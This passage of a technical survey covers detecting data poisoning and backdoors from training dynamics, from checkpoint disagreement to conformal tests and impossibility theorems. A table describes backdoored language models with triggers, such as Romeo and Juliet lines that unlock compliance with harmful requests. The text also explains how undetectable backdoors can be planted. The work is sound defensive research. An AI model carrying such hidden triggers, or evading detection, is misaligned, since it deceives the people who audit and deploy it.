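Replaying real checkpoints has worked best for a different problem, predicting when a network will make a mistake. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers.

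Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, proposed comparing the final network's predicted label with the labels that earlier checkpoints predict. They reasoned that predictions for training samples settle as the network learns, so if predictions for a new input settle in the same way, the network has probably learned to handle inputs like it.

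Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, restated the method with a simpler score. For $T$ checkpoints, it is

$$g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^k a_t(x)$$

where $a_t(x)$ is 1 if checkpoint $t$ predicts a different label from the final network, and 0 if it predicts the same one. The weight $(t/T)^k$ makes late disagreements count for more, and values of $k$ from 1 to 3 worked best. The model declines to answer if the score is above a chosen threshold.

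For example, suppose there are five checkpoints, $k = 2$, and the final network labels two pictures "dog". The first checkpoint labelled one of them "cat", and all later checkpoints labelled it "dog", so it scores $(1/5)^2 = 0.04$. Only the fourth checkpoint labelled the other picture "cat", so that picture scores $(4/5)^2 = 0.64$. The final network might be equally confident about both labels, but the second is less stable.

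In the 2022 experiments, a CIFAR-10 network misclassified 6.07% of all test pictures. Using an earlier version of the score to choose which 90% of the pictures the network should classify lowered the error rate on those pictures to 1.83%. Choosing them by the final network's confidence gave 2.78%, and the best competing method, which requires changes to training, gave 1.90%.

Rabanser later compared the score with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. The table gives accuracy on the pictures that each method answered, at 80% coverage:

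| Dataset | Accuracy on all pictures | Final network's confidence | Checkpoint disagreement | Ensemble | Ensemble with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Food101 | 81.1% | 87.1% | 89.9% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 77.6% | 87.6% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 89.7% |

Checkpoint disagreement outperformed the final network's confidence on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. It came close to the ensemble but needed one training run instead of ten. These results show that the replayed history of a single new input can contain useful information, at least about errors. The history consists of predicted labels, so it does not directly measure hidden features.

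The method works with only a small fraction of the checkpoints from a training run. Rabanser saved one after every 50 batches of 128 images, which produced about 1,560 checkpoints over 200 epochs of CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18, these take up roughly 70 GB. Using 25 to 50 of them gave good results at all levels of coverage, and 10 were enough when the model declined no more than 30% to 50% of inputs.

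The same approach works for tasks without classes. For regression, Rabanser replaced $a_t$ with the distance between the checkpoint's prediction and the final prediction. A defender could try the same with hidden features, but would first have to account for how feature coordinates change meaning during training.

### From likely errors to unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar input doesn't always cause much disagreement between checkpoints. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that a finished network's predictions approach a constant as inputs become less familiar. The disagreement score will be low if the most probable class stays the same from one checkpoint to the next, but it could be high if several classes are almost equally probable, because small changes in the weights could then keep changing the label.

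Rabanser tested the score on pictures of house numbers shown to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on adversarial examples. The score helped separate both from ordinary test pictures. Adversarial examples are a promising case because the attacker designed them to fool the final network, and earlier checkpoints may not misclassify them in the same way. Rabanser describes this evidence as preliminary because unfamiliar inputs and attacks vary so much.

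An earlier study of text also suggests that unfamiliar inputs don't all follow one pattern. In *Understanding Out-of-distribution*, Adila and Kang (2021) trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another. After each epoch, they recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer for training samples, familiar test samples and unfamiliar test samples.

One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. This works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". Training samples tended to remain difficult if they contradicted the shortcut, whereas unfamiliar samples tended to remain difficult if they supported it.

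A persistently low probability could therefore mean different things for the two groups. The study didn't build a detector, and a defender would need to know the correct answer for a new input to calculate these probabilities.

### Why a triggered input can look familiar

FSSD and the disagreement score both treat an input as ordinary if the network has learned a strong or stable response to it. A backdoor can produce this response. In the linear example, a new triggered input ends as far from the starting point as a clean one, so FSSD would give them the same score.

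The disagreement score does no better. Suppose the sign of the output is the predicted label. With the stronger trigger, the prediction matches the attacker's label from the first training step, so the score is zero. With the weaker trigger, the prediction differs from the attacker's label until $t \approx 4.3$ and matches it from then on. If training stops at $t = 17.5$, with evenly spaced checkpoints and $k = 2$, these early disagreements add up to only about 1.5% of the maximum score. The weighting that helps to predict errors gives little weight to the early disagreements that might have revealed the trigger.

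Real networks can also learn a backdoor early enough for this to happen. In Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 93% to 100% of triggered inputs already received the attacker's label at epoch 10 of 100. If those labels didn't change again, the disagreements would all fall in the first tenth of training and add up to at most about 0.1% of the maximum score. This is an inference from group averages, since neither the FSSD experiments nor Rabanser's tested backdoors. But Rabanser and colleagues did recognise the underlying weakness that predictions can settle on the wrong label.

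### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A trigger should stand out more clearly against a network that never trained on it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) applied this idea to language models. The method needs a suspect model and an anchor, which is a public model that the defender believes is clean.

Simply comparing the two models' activations would reveal many harmless differences. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore fine-tune the anchor, meaning that they train it further, until it reproduces the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{s}(x)$ and $h_l^{r}(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the anchor at layer $l$ for the last token of prompt $x$, the training minimises the average over these prompts of

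$$\sum_l \left\| h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. The defender then runs new prompts through both models and looks for those on which they still differ. One score adds up the distances between the activations at each layer. The other ignores their length and compares only their direction:

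$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \frac{h_l^{r}(x) \cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\|h_l^{r}(x)\|\,\|h_l^{s}(x)\|}\right)$$

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models, eight of which had backdoors. The table shows the direction-based scores for some of these models, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor.

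| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Triggering prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Favours redistribution | A claim to work for the federal government, with a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Repeats a hostile sentence | A fixed deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Complies with harmful requests | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
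| Complies with harmful requests | A memorised string at the end of the prompt | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Possible political censorship (DeepSeek) | Topics that are sensitive in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

All eight backdoors produced a strong signal on prompts that triggered them, but a defender wouldn't normally have any of those prompts. Prompts that come close to the trigger without activating the backdoor matter more in practice, because they could lead the defender towards the trigger. To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. For the Voldemort backdoor, general prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, although they didn't activate it.

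This test was somewhat favourable to the method. A language model generated the prompts without being told about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The method also can detect little when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. For the memorised string, the highest-ranking groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats. These results suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but did not help identify the string.

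Haselhorst and colleagues varied the number of training steps used to install a backdoor and applied the method to the resulting models. Within the first few dozen steps, prompts related to the trigger scored above 1.645 standard deviations, the threshold for the top 5%, while the backdoor still activated on many prompts that it should have ignored. The score continued to rise until the backdoor became stable. This suggests that hidden features can reveal a backdoor before it behaves consistently, although the measurement tracks groups of prompts rather than individual ones.

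For the four backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues built themselves, the comparison resembles a feature trajectory in one respect. They trained the suspect from the anchor, so the difference between the two models' activations before matching was the movement from the first checkpoint of that training to the last. Matching removes the part of this movement that ordinary prompts can explain, much as aligning two checkpoints removes a rotation shared by all inputs.

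The score, however, compares two models at one moment and doesn't record how training changed one into the other. It doesn't require checkpoints from the suspect model's training, so it can be used on a downloaded model. The defender has to do a short fine-tuning run for each suspect model, then two forward passes per prompt.

A suitable anchor is important. When Haselhorst and colleagues repeated the test on two of their backdoored Qwen models with an anchor from a different family, Llama, scores for triggering prompts fell from 7.7–10.4 standard deviations to 3.0–4.0. All the suspect models in the study had roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on much larger ones.

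## What can be proved about such signals?

Some proofs bound a detector's false-alarm rate, some guarantee that it catches poison, and others only explain why a signal appears. The false-alarm rate is the easiest to bound because it depends only on clean data, which the defender can sample. A guarantee that the detector catches poison has to assume something about the attacker.

### Limiting false alarms

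Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any suspicion score into a test with a known false positive rate. The defender sets aside $n$ trusted clean samples $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and ranks a new input $x$ among them. If high scores $s$ are suspicious, the input's conformal p-value is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

For a clean input, the probability that $p(x) \le t$ is at most $t$ for every threshold $t$. The proof's only assumption is that the scores of the clean samples, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

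Suppose the defender has 99 trusted samples and two of them score higher than the new input. The new input's p-value is $3/100 = 0.03$. A defender who flags p-values at or below 0.05 flags any input that ranks in the top five out of 100. A clean input is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 5% chance of being flagged by mistake.

This argument holds whatever the score measures. If the score were a random number, the false positive rate would still be 5%, and the detector would catch 5% of the poison. The bound therefore gives no information about the detection rate (statistical power).

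Scores based on training history can easily break exchangeability, because losses usually fall further on training samples than on new ones. A defender who screens a training set must therefore train on the trusted samples too, as BaDLoss does, while a defender who screens new inputs must keep the trusted samples out of training. Training on the samples under test doesn't itself break exchangeability. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that scores that adapt to the data can remain exchangeable even though they are no longer independent.

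To use BaDLoss, the defender would also have to split the trusted samples into two groups. BaDLoss scores samples by their distance from trusted trajectories, and the trusted samples that define those distances can't also be used for the ranking. An attacker could still break the assumption by altering only the easiest pictures, because the remaining clean pictures would then be harder than the trusted ones.

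The number of trusted samples also limits how small a p-value can be. With 250, the minimum is $1/251$, or about 0.4%. Even a defender who flags only the samples that outscore all 250 should expect up to about 200 false alarms among 50,000 clean samples.

The 5% in the example is also an average over possible sets of trusted samples. With 99 trusted samples, about one defender in 20 would draw a set that gives an actual false positive rate above 9%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values for which the limit holds for the particular trusted set in use, at all thresholds at once, with a probability the defender chooses in advance. The adjustment can lower the detection rate.

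### Testing a whole dataset

A defender who screens thousands of samples may care more about precision. The false discovery rate is the expected share of clean samples among those flagged. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this rate is hard to control mainly because all the p-values depend on the same trusted samples, so they aren't independent.

Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the average share of clean samples among those flagged within a chosen limit. For $m$ samples and a limit of 10%, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.1k/m$, and flags those $k$ samples. With 50,000 samples and 250 trusted ones, the smallest possible p-value is $1/251$, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least 1,993 samples. If 500 of the samples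 were poisoned and perfectly separated from the rest, it could catch them only by also flagging at least 1,493 clean ones, and it would usually flag nothing.

The dependence is a bigger problem when the defender tests whether the dataset contains any poison at all. Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into a single test, should raise a false alarm 5% of the time at the usual setting. Bates and colleagues show that this rate rises to 20.5% when there are three times as many test samples as trusted ones, and approaches 50% as the ratio grows. Their formula gives about 45% for 50,000 test samples and 250 trusted ones. They also give a corrected threshold.

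The formal result behind the checkpoint-disagreement score is much weaker. Rabanser and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its average, to bound how often a training sample would show a given pattern of disagreements with its final label. For a disagreement at checkpoint $t$, the bound is $e_t/(1-e_t)$, where $e_t$ is the share of training samples whose label at that checkpoint differs from their final label. If $e_t$ is 2%, the bound is 2.04%, which is slightly looser than the 2% found by counting.

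Rabanser and colleagues' lemma describes this as the probability that the input was in the training set, but their proof bounds how often training samples behave this way, which is a different quantity. Neither quantity limits errors on new inputs, and they say they give no formal correctness guarantees. The evidence for the score is experimental, and it concerns predicted labels rather than hidden features.

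### Why no detector catches every backdoor

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, without changing the labels, and a network trained on the result was more likely to classify other pictures as cats if they contained a hat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic, and a dataset could contain cats in hats without any attacker.

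A backdoor can exist even in untouched data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture tends to make an ImageNet network label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers tends to make a CIFAR-10 network label it "deer". These examples support the argument but don't prove it.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a formal version. Their detector has to decide whether a training set contains poison. It sees every training sample and knows the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than any number of trusted samples could provide. It must work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that hardly overlap, in the sense that their total variation distance is at least $1-\beta$. (This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.)

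If the number of possible samples is infinite and $\beta$ is above zero, every such detector does no better than chance against some attack. If the number is finite, the detector needs a minimum number of training samples, which for CIFAR-10 images is about $10^{3697}$ at an error rate of 10% and $\beta = 0.001$. A corollary extends the result to judging single inputs.

A simple case suggests where such numbers come from. Suppose clean pictures are drawn uniformly at random from a huge set, and the attacker draws poison from a secret random subset containing 0.1% of it. The two distributions barely overlap, but as long as no picture appears twice, the poisoned dataset looks like any other random selection from the full set. Repeats become likely only when the number of samples approaches the square root of the subset's size. For pictures of CIFAR-10's size, that is also around $10^{3697}$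 samples.

The theorem applies to detectors that use feature and loss trajectories from saved checkpoints, as well as to those that use only the finished network. A defender who trains a network on suspect data computes every trajectory from that data and some random numbers, and the theorem already covers detectors that use randomness.

The theorem has limited practical force because it doesn't require the attack to succeed. A network would probably learn nothing useful from a secret random subset whose examples share no pattern. The theorem is also consistent with a detector that works well against many attacks but fails against at least one. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detection requires assumptions about the attacker or the data.

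### When the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, an assumption tied to the attack's success. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". They train many networks on random subsets of the data and record each network's margin on each sample. The margin is the network's raw score for the sample's label minus its highest raw score for any other class.

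For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on samples with that feature when exactly $k$ others with it are in the training subset. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If $p$ samples carry the trigger and each subset contains a fraction $q$ of the data, the formal assumption is that, for every other feature $\phi$ carried by $p$ samples,

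$$s_{\text{trigger}}(qp) \ge s_\phi(qp) + \delta, \qquad \delta > 0$$

The second assumption is that a linear formula predicts the margins well. The formula gives each pair of samples a weight $w_{z,i}$, which estimates how much including sample $i$ in training raises the margin on sample $z$. The algorithm then looks for the set $V$ of $p$ samples that maximises

$$\sum_{z \in V} \left( \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i \in V} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p} \sum_{i \notin V} w_{z,i} \right)$$

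where $n$ is the size of the training set. These are the samples that help one another most, compared with the help they get from the rest of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best set consists of exactly the samples carrying the trigger if $\delta > 2pCrn^{1/4}$, where $r$ is the root-mean-square error of the linear formula and $C$ is a constant. The proof treats $\delta$ as a total over the $p$ samples. For an average gap per sample, as in the assumption above, the condition becomes $\delta > 2Crn^{1/4}$.

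Even this may be hard to satisfy. If 750 poisoned samples together raise the margin by 10, each adds about 0.013 on average. With 50,000 training samples, $r$ would have to be below about $0.0004/C$. The proof doesn't give a value for $C$, so the experiments couldn't test the inequality directly and instead tested whether the estimated strengths picked out the poisoned samples.

The guarantee also covers only the best possible set, which the practical algorithm may not find. Finding that set is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, and the defender doesn't know $p$. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore try several values of $p$, run a greedy search from 1,000 random starting points for each, and give high scores to samples that often appear in the results. Each experiment required training 100,000 networks.

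Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the greedy scores had AUROCs between 0.744 and 0.955. Networks retrained without the highest-scoring 10% of samples (20% in one case) correctly classified 83% to 85% of triggered test pictures, compared with 11% to 76% before retraining. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86–87% to 83–85%.

In one test, the strongest-feature assumption failed at first. With 5% of the data poisoned, random halves of the dataset already contained so much poison that adding more didn't change the margin. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero, although the backdoor worked very well. Using 30% of the data in each subset fixed this, raising the AUROC from 0.609 to 0.993 in a check that used the true poison labels. A defender wouldn't have those labels to diagnose the failure.

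The assumption would also fail if two equally strong triggers affected the same number of samples. In clean data, the strongest feature is a natural one, such as a rare breed of dog, so the algorithm would discard useful samples. It is hard to tell from most defence research how often this happens. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all studies test only backdoored models and don't report false positives on clean ones.

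### How far apart the hidden features must be

The guarantee behind spectral signatures concerns hidden features directly, though only those of a finished network. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned share of a class, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of the clean features, and of the poisoned ones, in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate if their averages satisfy

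$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\pi}$$

Clean and poisoned samples are separated if there is a threshold on the distance from the overall average, measured along the direction of greatest variance, with less than a share $\pi$ of the clean samples above it and less than a share $\pi$ of the poisoned samples below it. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned samples, up to 12 poisoned samples can fall below the threshold and up to 237 clean ones above it.

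The proof works because the gap between the clean and poisoned averages adds variance along the line joining them. The added variance is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the squared distance. At the required distance this comes to $6(1-\pi)\sigma^2$, while the variance within each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. The direction of greatest variance must therefore lie partly along the line between the two averages.

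Rarer poison contributes less to the variance, so it has to lie further away. The required distance is about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the class is poisoned, $24\sigma$ at 1% and $77\sigma$ at 0.1%.

Real backdoors can be detected even when the two groups are much closer than this. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned images of cars to the cat class, the average features of the class moved by 7.3. If 500 of the 5,500 images were poisoned, as in their plot, the averages of the clean and poisoned images were about 81 apart. The clean features had a standard deviation of about 14 in their most variable direction, so the theorem would require a distance of about 117. The scores still separated the groups clearly.

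The theorem applies to any vectors, so a defender could join a sample's features from $T$ checkpoints into one long vector. If the gap between the averages is the same at every checkpoint, the squared distance between them grows by a factor of $T$. But if each sample deviates from its group's average in the same way throughout training, $\sigma^2$ also grows by that factor, so the defender gains nothing. If the deviations at different checkpoints are unrelated, $\sigma^2$ stays the same and the condition can hold for a poisoned share $T$ times smaller. Features change gradually, so neighbouring checkpoints probably add little.

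### A limit on how far an input can move

For feature trajectories, a simple bound follows from the speed equation given earlier. Suppose that the kernel between an input $x$ and every training sample has size at most $\varepsilon$ throughout training. (If the kernel is a matrix, its size is the most it can stretch a vector.) The distance travelled can't exceed the integral of the speed, so

$$\|F_T(x) - F_0(x)\| \le \int_0^T \sum_{m=1}^{M} \|\Theta_t(x, x_m)\|\,\|\partial_m \mathcal{L}\|\,dt \le \varepsilon \sum_{m=1}^{M} \int_0^T \|\partial_m \mathcal{L}\|\,dt$$

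The sum on the right is the total pull of the training samples over the whole run, and it is the same for every input. In the linear example with the weaker trigger ($\alpha = 3$), it comes to 1.44 if training continues until the model fits the data. The table applies the bound to five inputs:

| Input | Largest kernel value | Bound on movement | Actual net movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, $(0, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
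| Slightly familiar, $(0.1, 0, 1)$ | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Clean, $(1, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Half-strength trigger, $(1, 1.5, 0)$ | 5.5 | 7.94 | 0 |
| Poisoned training sample, $(1, 3, 0)$ | 10 | 14.4 | 1.00 |

The bound is fairly tight for the slightly familiar input. But a detector with a guarantee would also need a lower bound on how far normal inputs move, and a large kernel value doesn't provide one. The input with the half-strength trigger shares a lot with the training data, but the effects of clean and poisoned samples on it cancel out, so it ends where it started. A test for small net movement would wrongly flag it as unfamiliar.

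The bound gives almost no information about poisoned samples in the training set, because such a sample's kernel value with itself is usually large, so $\varepsilon$ can't be small. For the poisoned sample in the table, the bound is 14 times the actual movement.

Real networks create further difficulties. A bias term adds 1 to every kernel value in the linear example, which makes the bound loose even for the completely unfamiliar input. The kernel also changes during training, so measuring it once isn't enough. With the logistic loss that many classifiers use, the pulls may fade so slowly that their total keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time.

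*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses the same integral to explain why unfamiliar inputs stay near their starting point, but doesn't prove that they separate from familiar ones. The 2024 thesis *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* gives an exact formula that splits a network's prediction into contributions from each training sample along the training path. It connects this formula to existing out-of-distribution detectors and suggests that using the whole path would make them more rigorous, but the formula doesn't guarantee a detection rate.

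### Theorems about the order of learning

No published theorem appears to show that the feature trajectories of poisoned and clean samples separate. The closest result, in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), concerns the losses of accidentally mislabeled samples.

It analyses a two-layer network that sorts inputs into two classes. Each input has two parts: a signal that depends on its true class, and random noise unique to that sample. A constant fraction of the labels, less than half, is wrong. The proof also assumes that the inputs have many dimensions compared with the number of samples, and the signal and noise have comparable importance.

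Let $\gamma$ measure how strongly the network has learned the shared signal, and $\rho$ how strongly it has memorised a particular sample's noise. For a clean sample, both push the output towards the given label, so the output in that direction is roughly $\gamma + \rho$. For a mislabelled sample, the signal pushes the output away from the given label, so the output towards that label is roughly $\rho - \gamma$. By the theorem, there is a time $T_1$ at which $\gamma$ is larger than every $\rho$, so the network predicts the true class of every sample, including the mislabelled ones.

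The logistic loss equals $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when the output is exactly zero. So at $T_1$, the loss is at most $\log 2$ on every clean sample and at least $\log 2$ on every mislabelled one. With further training, the network memorises the noise and fits a constant fraction of the wrong labels.

In an experiment on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy on the wrong labels also fell at first, then rose to 100%. The defender can't calculate $T_1$ in practice, but the paper suggests stopping when accuracy on validation data peaks.

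This result guarantees that bad samples can be caught, but the guarantee doesn't extend to backdoors. In the paper's setup, mislabelled samples have nothing in common except their wrong labels, and their noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so learning one hardly helps with the others. Poisoned samples, however, share a trigger. In the linear example with the stronger trigger, the model fits the poison slightly before the clean data, so a defender who kept the samples with the lowest loss would keep the poison. The paper lists adversarial noise as future work.

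In *Training Guarantees of Neural Network Classification Two-Sample Tests by Kernel Analysis*, Khurana, Cheng and Cloninger (2024) study a network trained to output $+1$ on one dataset and $-1$ on another. They prove that, with high probability, the network's average outputs on the two datasets differ by a chosen amount earlier in training if the datasets come from different distributions than if they come from the same one.

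The proof assumes that the difference between the distributions lies mostly in patterns the network can learn quickly from its starting weights. It also requires training to be short enough for the kernel to stay close to its initial value, but long enough for the difference to show.

A defender could use such a test to check whether a suspect dataset differs from a trusted one. The test would use the network's outputs to compare the datasets as a whole, so it would not identify the poisoned samples. Rare poison would also be hard to detect, because if 1% of the suspect data is poisoned, the two distributions differ by only 1% of the difference between clean and poisoned data.

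The theories by Flynn and colleagues and by Seddik and Seddik describe only the trained model, so they don't compare the paths of individual samples either.

### Backdoors that leave no trace in training

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a different attacker, a company that a customer pays to train a model. The company can plant a backdoor that lets it change the model's output on any input by altering the input slightly.

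One of their results concerns random-feature models, in which random numbers fix the hidden features at the start and training adjusts only the output layer. The company runs the standard training algorithm correctly on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from one made without tampering, even with access to the weights, training data and random numbers.

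Feature trajectories can't help here because the hidden features never change. Loss trajectories can't help either. Anyone with the data and the random numbers can repeat the training run and compute every loss. If those losses revealed the backdoor, an efficient algorithm could find it, but the theorem rules out any such algorithm. Screening the data would also fail, since none of it is poisoned.

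Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second kind of backdoor, based on digital signatures, that an attacker can add to any finished classifier. A user who can only submit inputs and observe outputs can't feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Because the attacker adds the backdoor after training, the training history alone would not reveal it. A defender who had the last checkpoint from before the change could, however, compare its weights with those of the delivered model.

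To rule out tampering with the random numbers, a defender has to control how training begins. The customer could supply the numbers, require proof that the company sampled them properly, or have several independent servers generate them together. The customer would also need proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm, and producing that proof takes considerably more computation than training alone. These measures help little when the customer relies on the company to design the training procedure.

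These theorems don't show that data poisoning can be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that it can usually be detected, citing the success of spectral signatures. Their proof for random-feature models doesn't extend to networks that learn their hidden features. It also covers only comparisons between the models themselves, so a defender might still notice something unusual about the altered inputs when the attacker uses them.

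## How does the signal depend on the training regime?

The random-feature models that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed have hidden features that never change. A network whose layers are all trained can behave much like these models in the lazy regime, where its hidden features barely change but its outputs still change enough to fit the labels. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, hidden features change substantially to fit the data.

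Two networks trained on the same poisoned data could have similar loss trajectories even though only one has feature trajectories worth recording.

### Why features can stay still while the loss falls

A model with two weights, $w$ and $a$, is enough to show this. Its hidden feature is $h = wx$, and its output is

$$f = \frac{a\,w\,x - 1}{\gamma}$$

The only training input is $x = 1$, with label 1. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at 0. The constant $\gamma$ sets the scale of the output, which is very sensitive to the weights when $\gamma$ is small. Training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-1)^2$ with a step size proportional to $\gamma^2$, which keeps the speed of learning comparable across values of $\gamma$. The two weights stay equal, so training ends when their shared value $w$ satisfies $w^2 = 1 + \gamma$.

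| | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output, start to end | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Loss, start to end | 0.5 to 0 | 0.5 to 0 |
| Time until the output is within 0.1 of the label | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Hidden feature, start to end | 1 to 1.414 | 1 to 1.005 |

The loss falls to zero in both cases, but the hidden feature moves 83 times less in the lazy case. A defender who stored the feature at 16-bit precision, where neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, would see only about five distinct steps. Higher precision would recover the feature's path, but in this model that path would mostly be a smaller copy of the output's path.

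Large starting weights have the same effect as a small $\gamma$. If both weights start at 10, $\gamma = 1$, and 100 is subtracted instead of 1, the hidden feature moves from 10 to 10.05, also a change of 0.5%.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that a single finite network can be lazy or rich depending on how its output is scaled. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), networks with small initial weights learned compact, low-dimensional representations, while the representations in lazy networks stayed high-dimensional and depended on the random initial weights.

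Width matters too. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, give an equation for a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units. In simplified notation, the value of a hidden unit for input $x$ is

$$h(x,t) = h(x,0) + \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{N}} \int_0^t \sum_m \Delta_m(s)\, g_m(s)\, K(x, x_m)\, ds$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the remaining error on training sample $m$, $g_m$ measures how strongly the unit affects the output for that sample, and $K$ is the similarity of the raw inputs. With a common default scaling, $\gamma$ is 1, so each unit moves less as the layer gets wider. Going from 64 to 4,096 units reduces each unit's movement by a factor of eight. An alternative scaling sets $\gamma = \gamma_0\sqrt{N}$, so the movement depends on $\gamma_0$ instead of width. As $\gamma_0$ approaches zero, the hidden layer stops moving.

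The learning rate and the length of training also have an effect. Graldi and colleagues found that longer training at a reasonably large learning rate moved networks further from the lazy regime.

### How to tell which regime a network is in

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) lists three common checks: how far the weights have moved, which neurons are active, and how much the gradient similarity kernel has changed. A more direct check compares the hidden features at two checkpoints. As *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) points out, every finite network learns features to some extent, so the useful quantity is the size of the change.

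Graldi and colleagues measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $K_t$ is the similarity matrix $H_t H_t^{\top}$ described earlier, computed after subtracting the average feature vector, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2 \rangle}{\|K_1\|\,\|K_2\|}$$

where $\langle K_1, K_2 \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means that the samples have kept the same relations to one another, even if all the features have rotated or grown together.

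In their main experiment, they split CIFAR-10 into a sequence of tasks. After the network learned one task, they tracked how its features for that task's images changed while it learned the rest. The features changed very little below a critical value of $\gamma_0$, but the change grew sharply above it. They suggest that this sharp increase may partly come from their choice of learning rate, which rises with the square of $\gamma_0$.

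Like any single score for a whole dataset, CKA can miss changes in a small poisoned group. Suppose a network's features form two equal clusters, one for each class, and 1% of the samples cross from one cluster to the other. CKA falls only from 1 to 0.96, or to 0.996 if 0.1% of the samples cross. A network could therefore look lazy by this measure even if every poisoned sample moved to the other cluster.

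### The problem with assuming a fixed kernel

The earlier speed equation is easiest to solve if the gradient similarity kernel $\Theta$ stays fixed during training. But a fixed kernel usually means that hidden features hardly change. Graldi and colleagues write the kernel of a network's output as a sum over layers, where each term is the similarity of two inputs' features times the similarity of their gradients. If training reorganises the features, the kernel generally changes too.

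A fixed-kernel explanation of why the representations of familiar inputs move and those of unfamiliar inputs stay put is therefore most accurate for networks whose representations move little. The linear example in the earlier sections avoids this problem because it has only one layer. The speed equation still holds when the kernel changes, but it is then much harder to solve.

The tension is smaller if movement is measured as total distance. When each of $N$ units moves by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the whole feature vector moves a distance that doesn't shrink with width. The vector's length grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so the movement becomes a smaller fraction of it as width increases. With 4,096 units, a vector of length 64 might move a distance of 1. A detector that subtracts the first checkpoint could still measure this movement, but ratios of distances to class centres would barely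 change.

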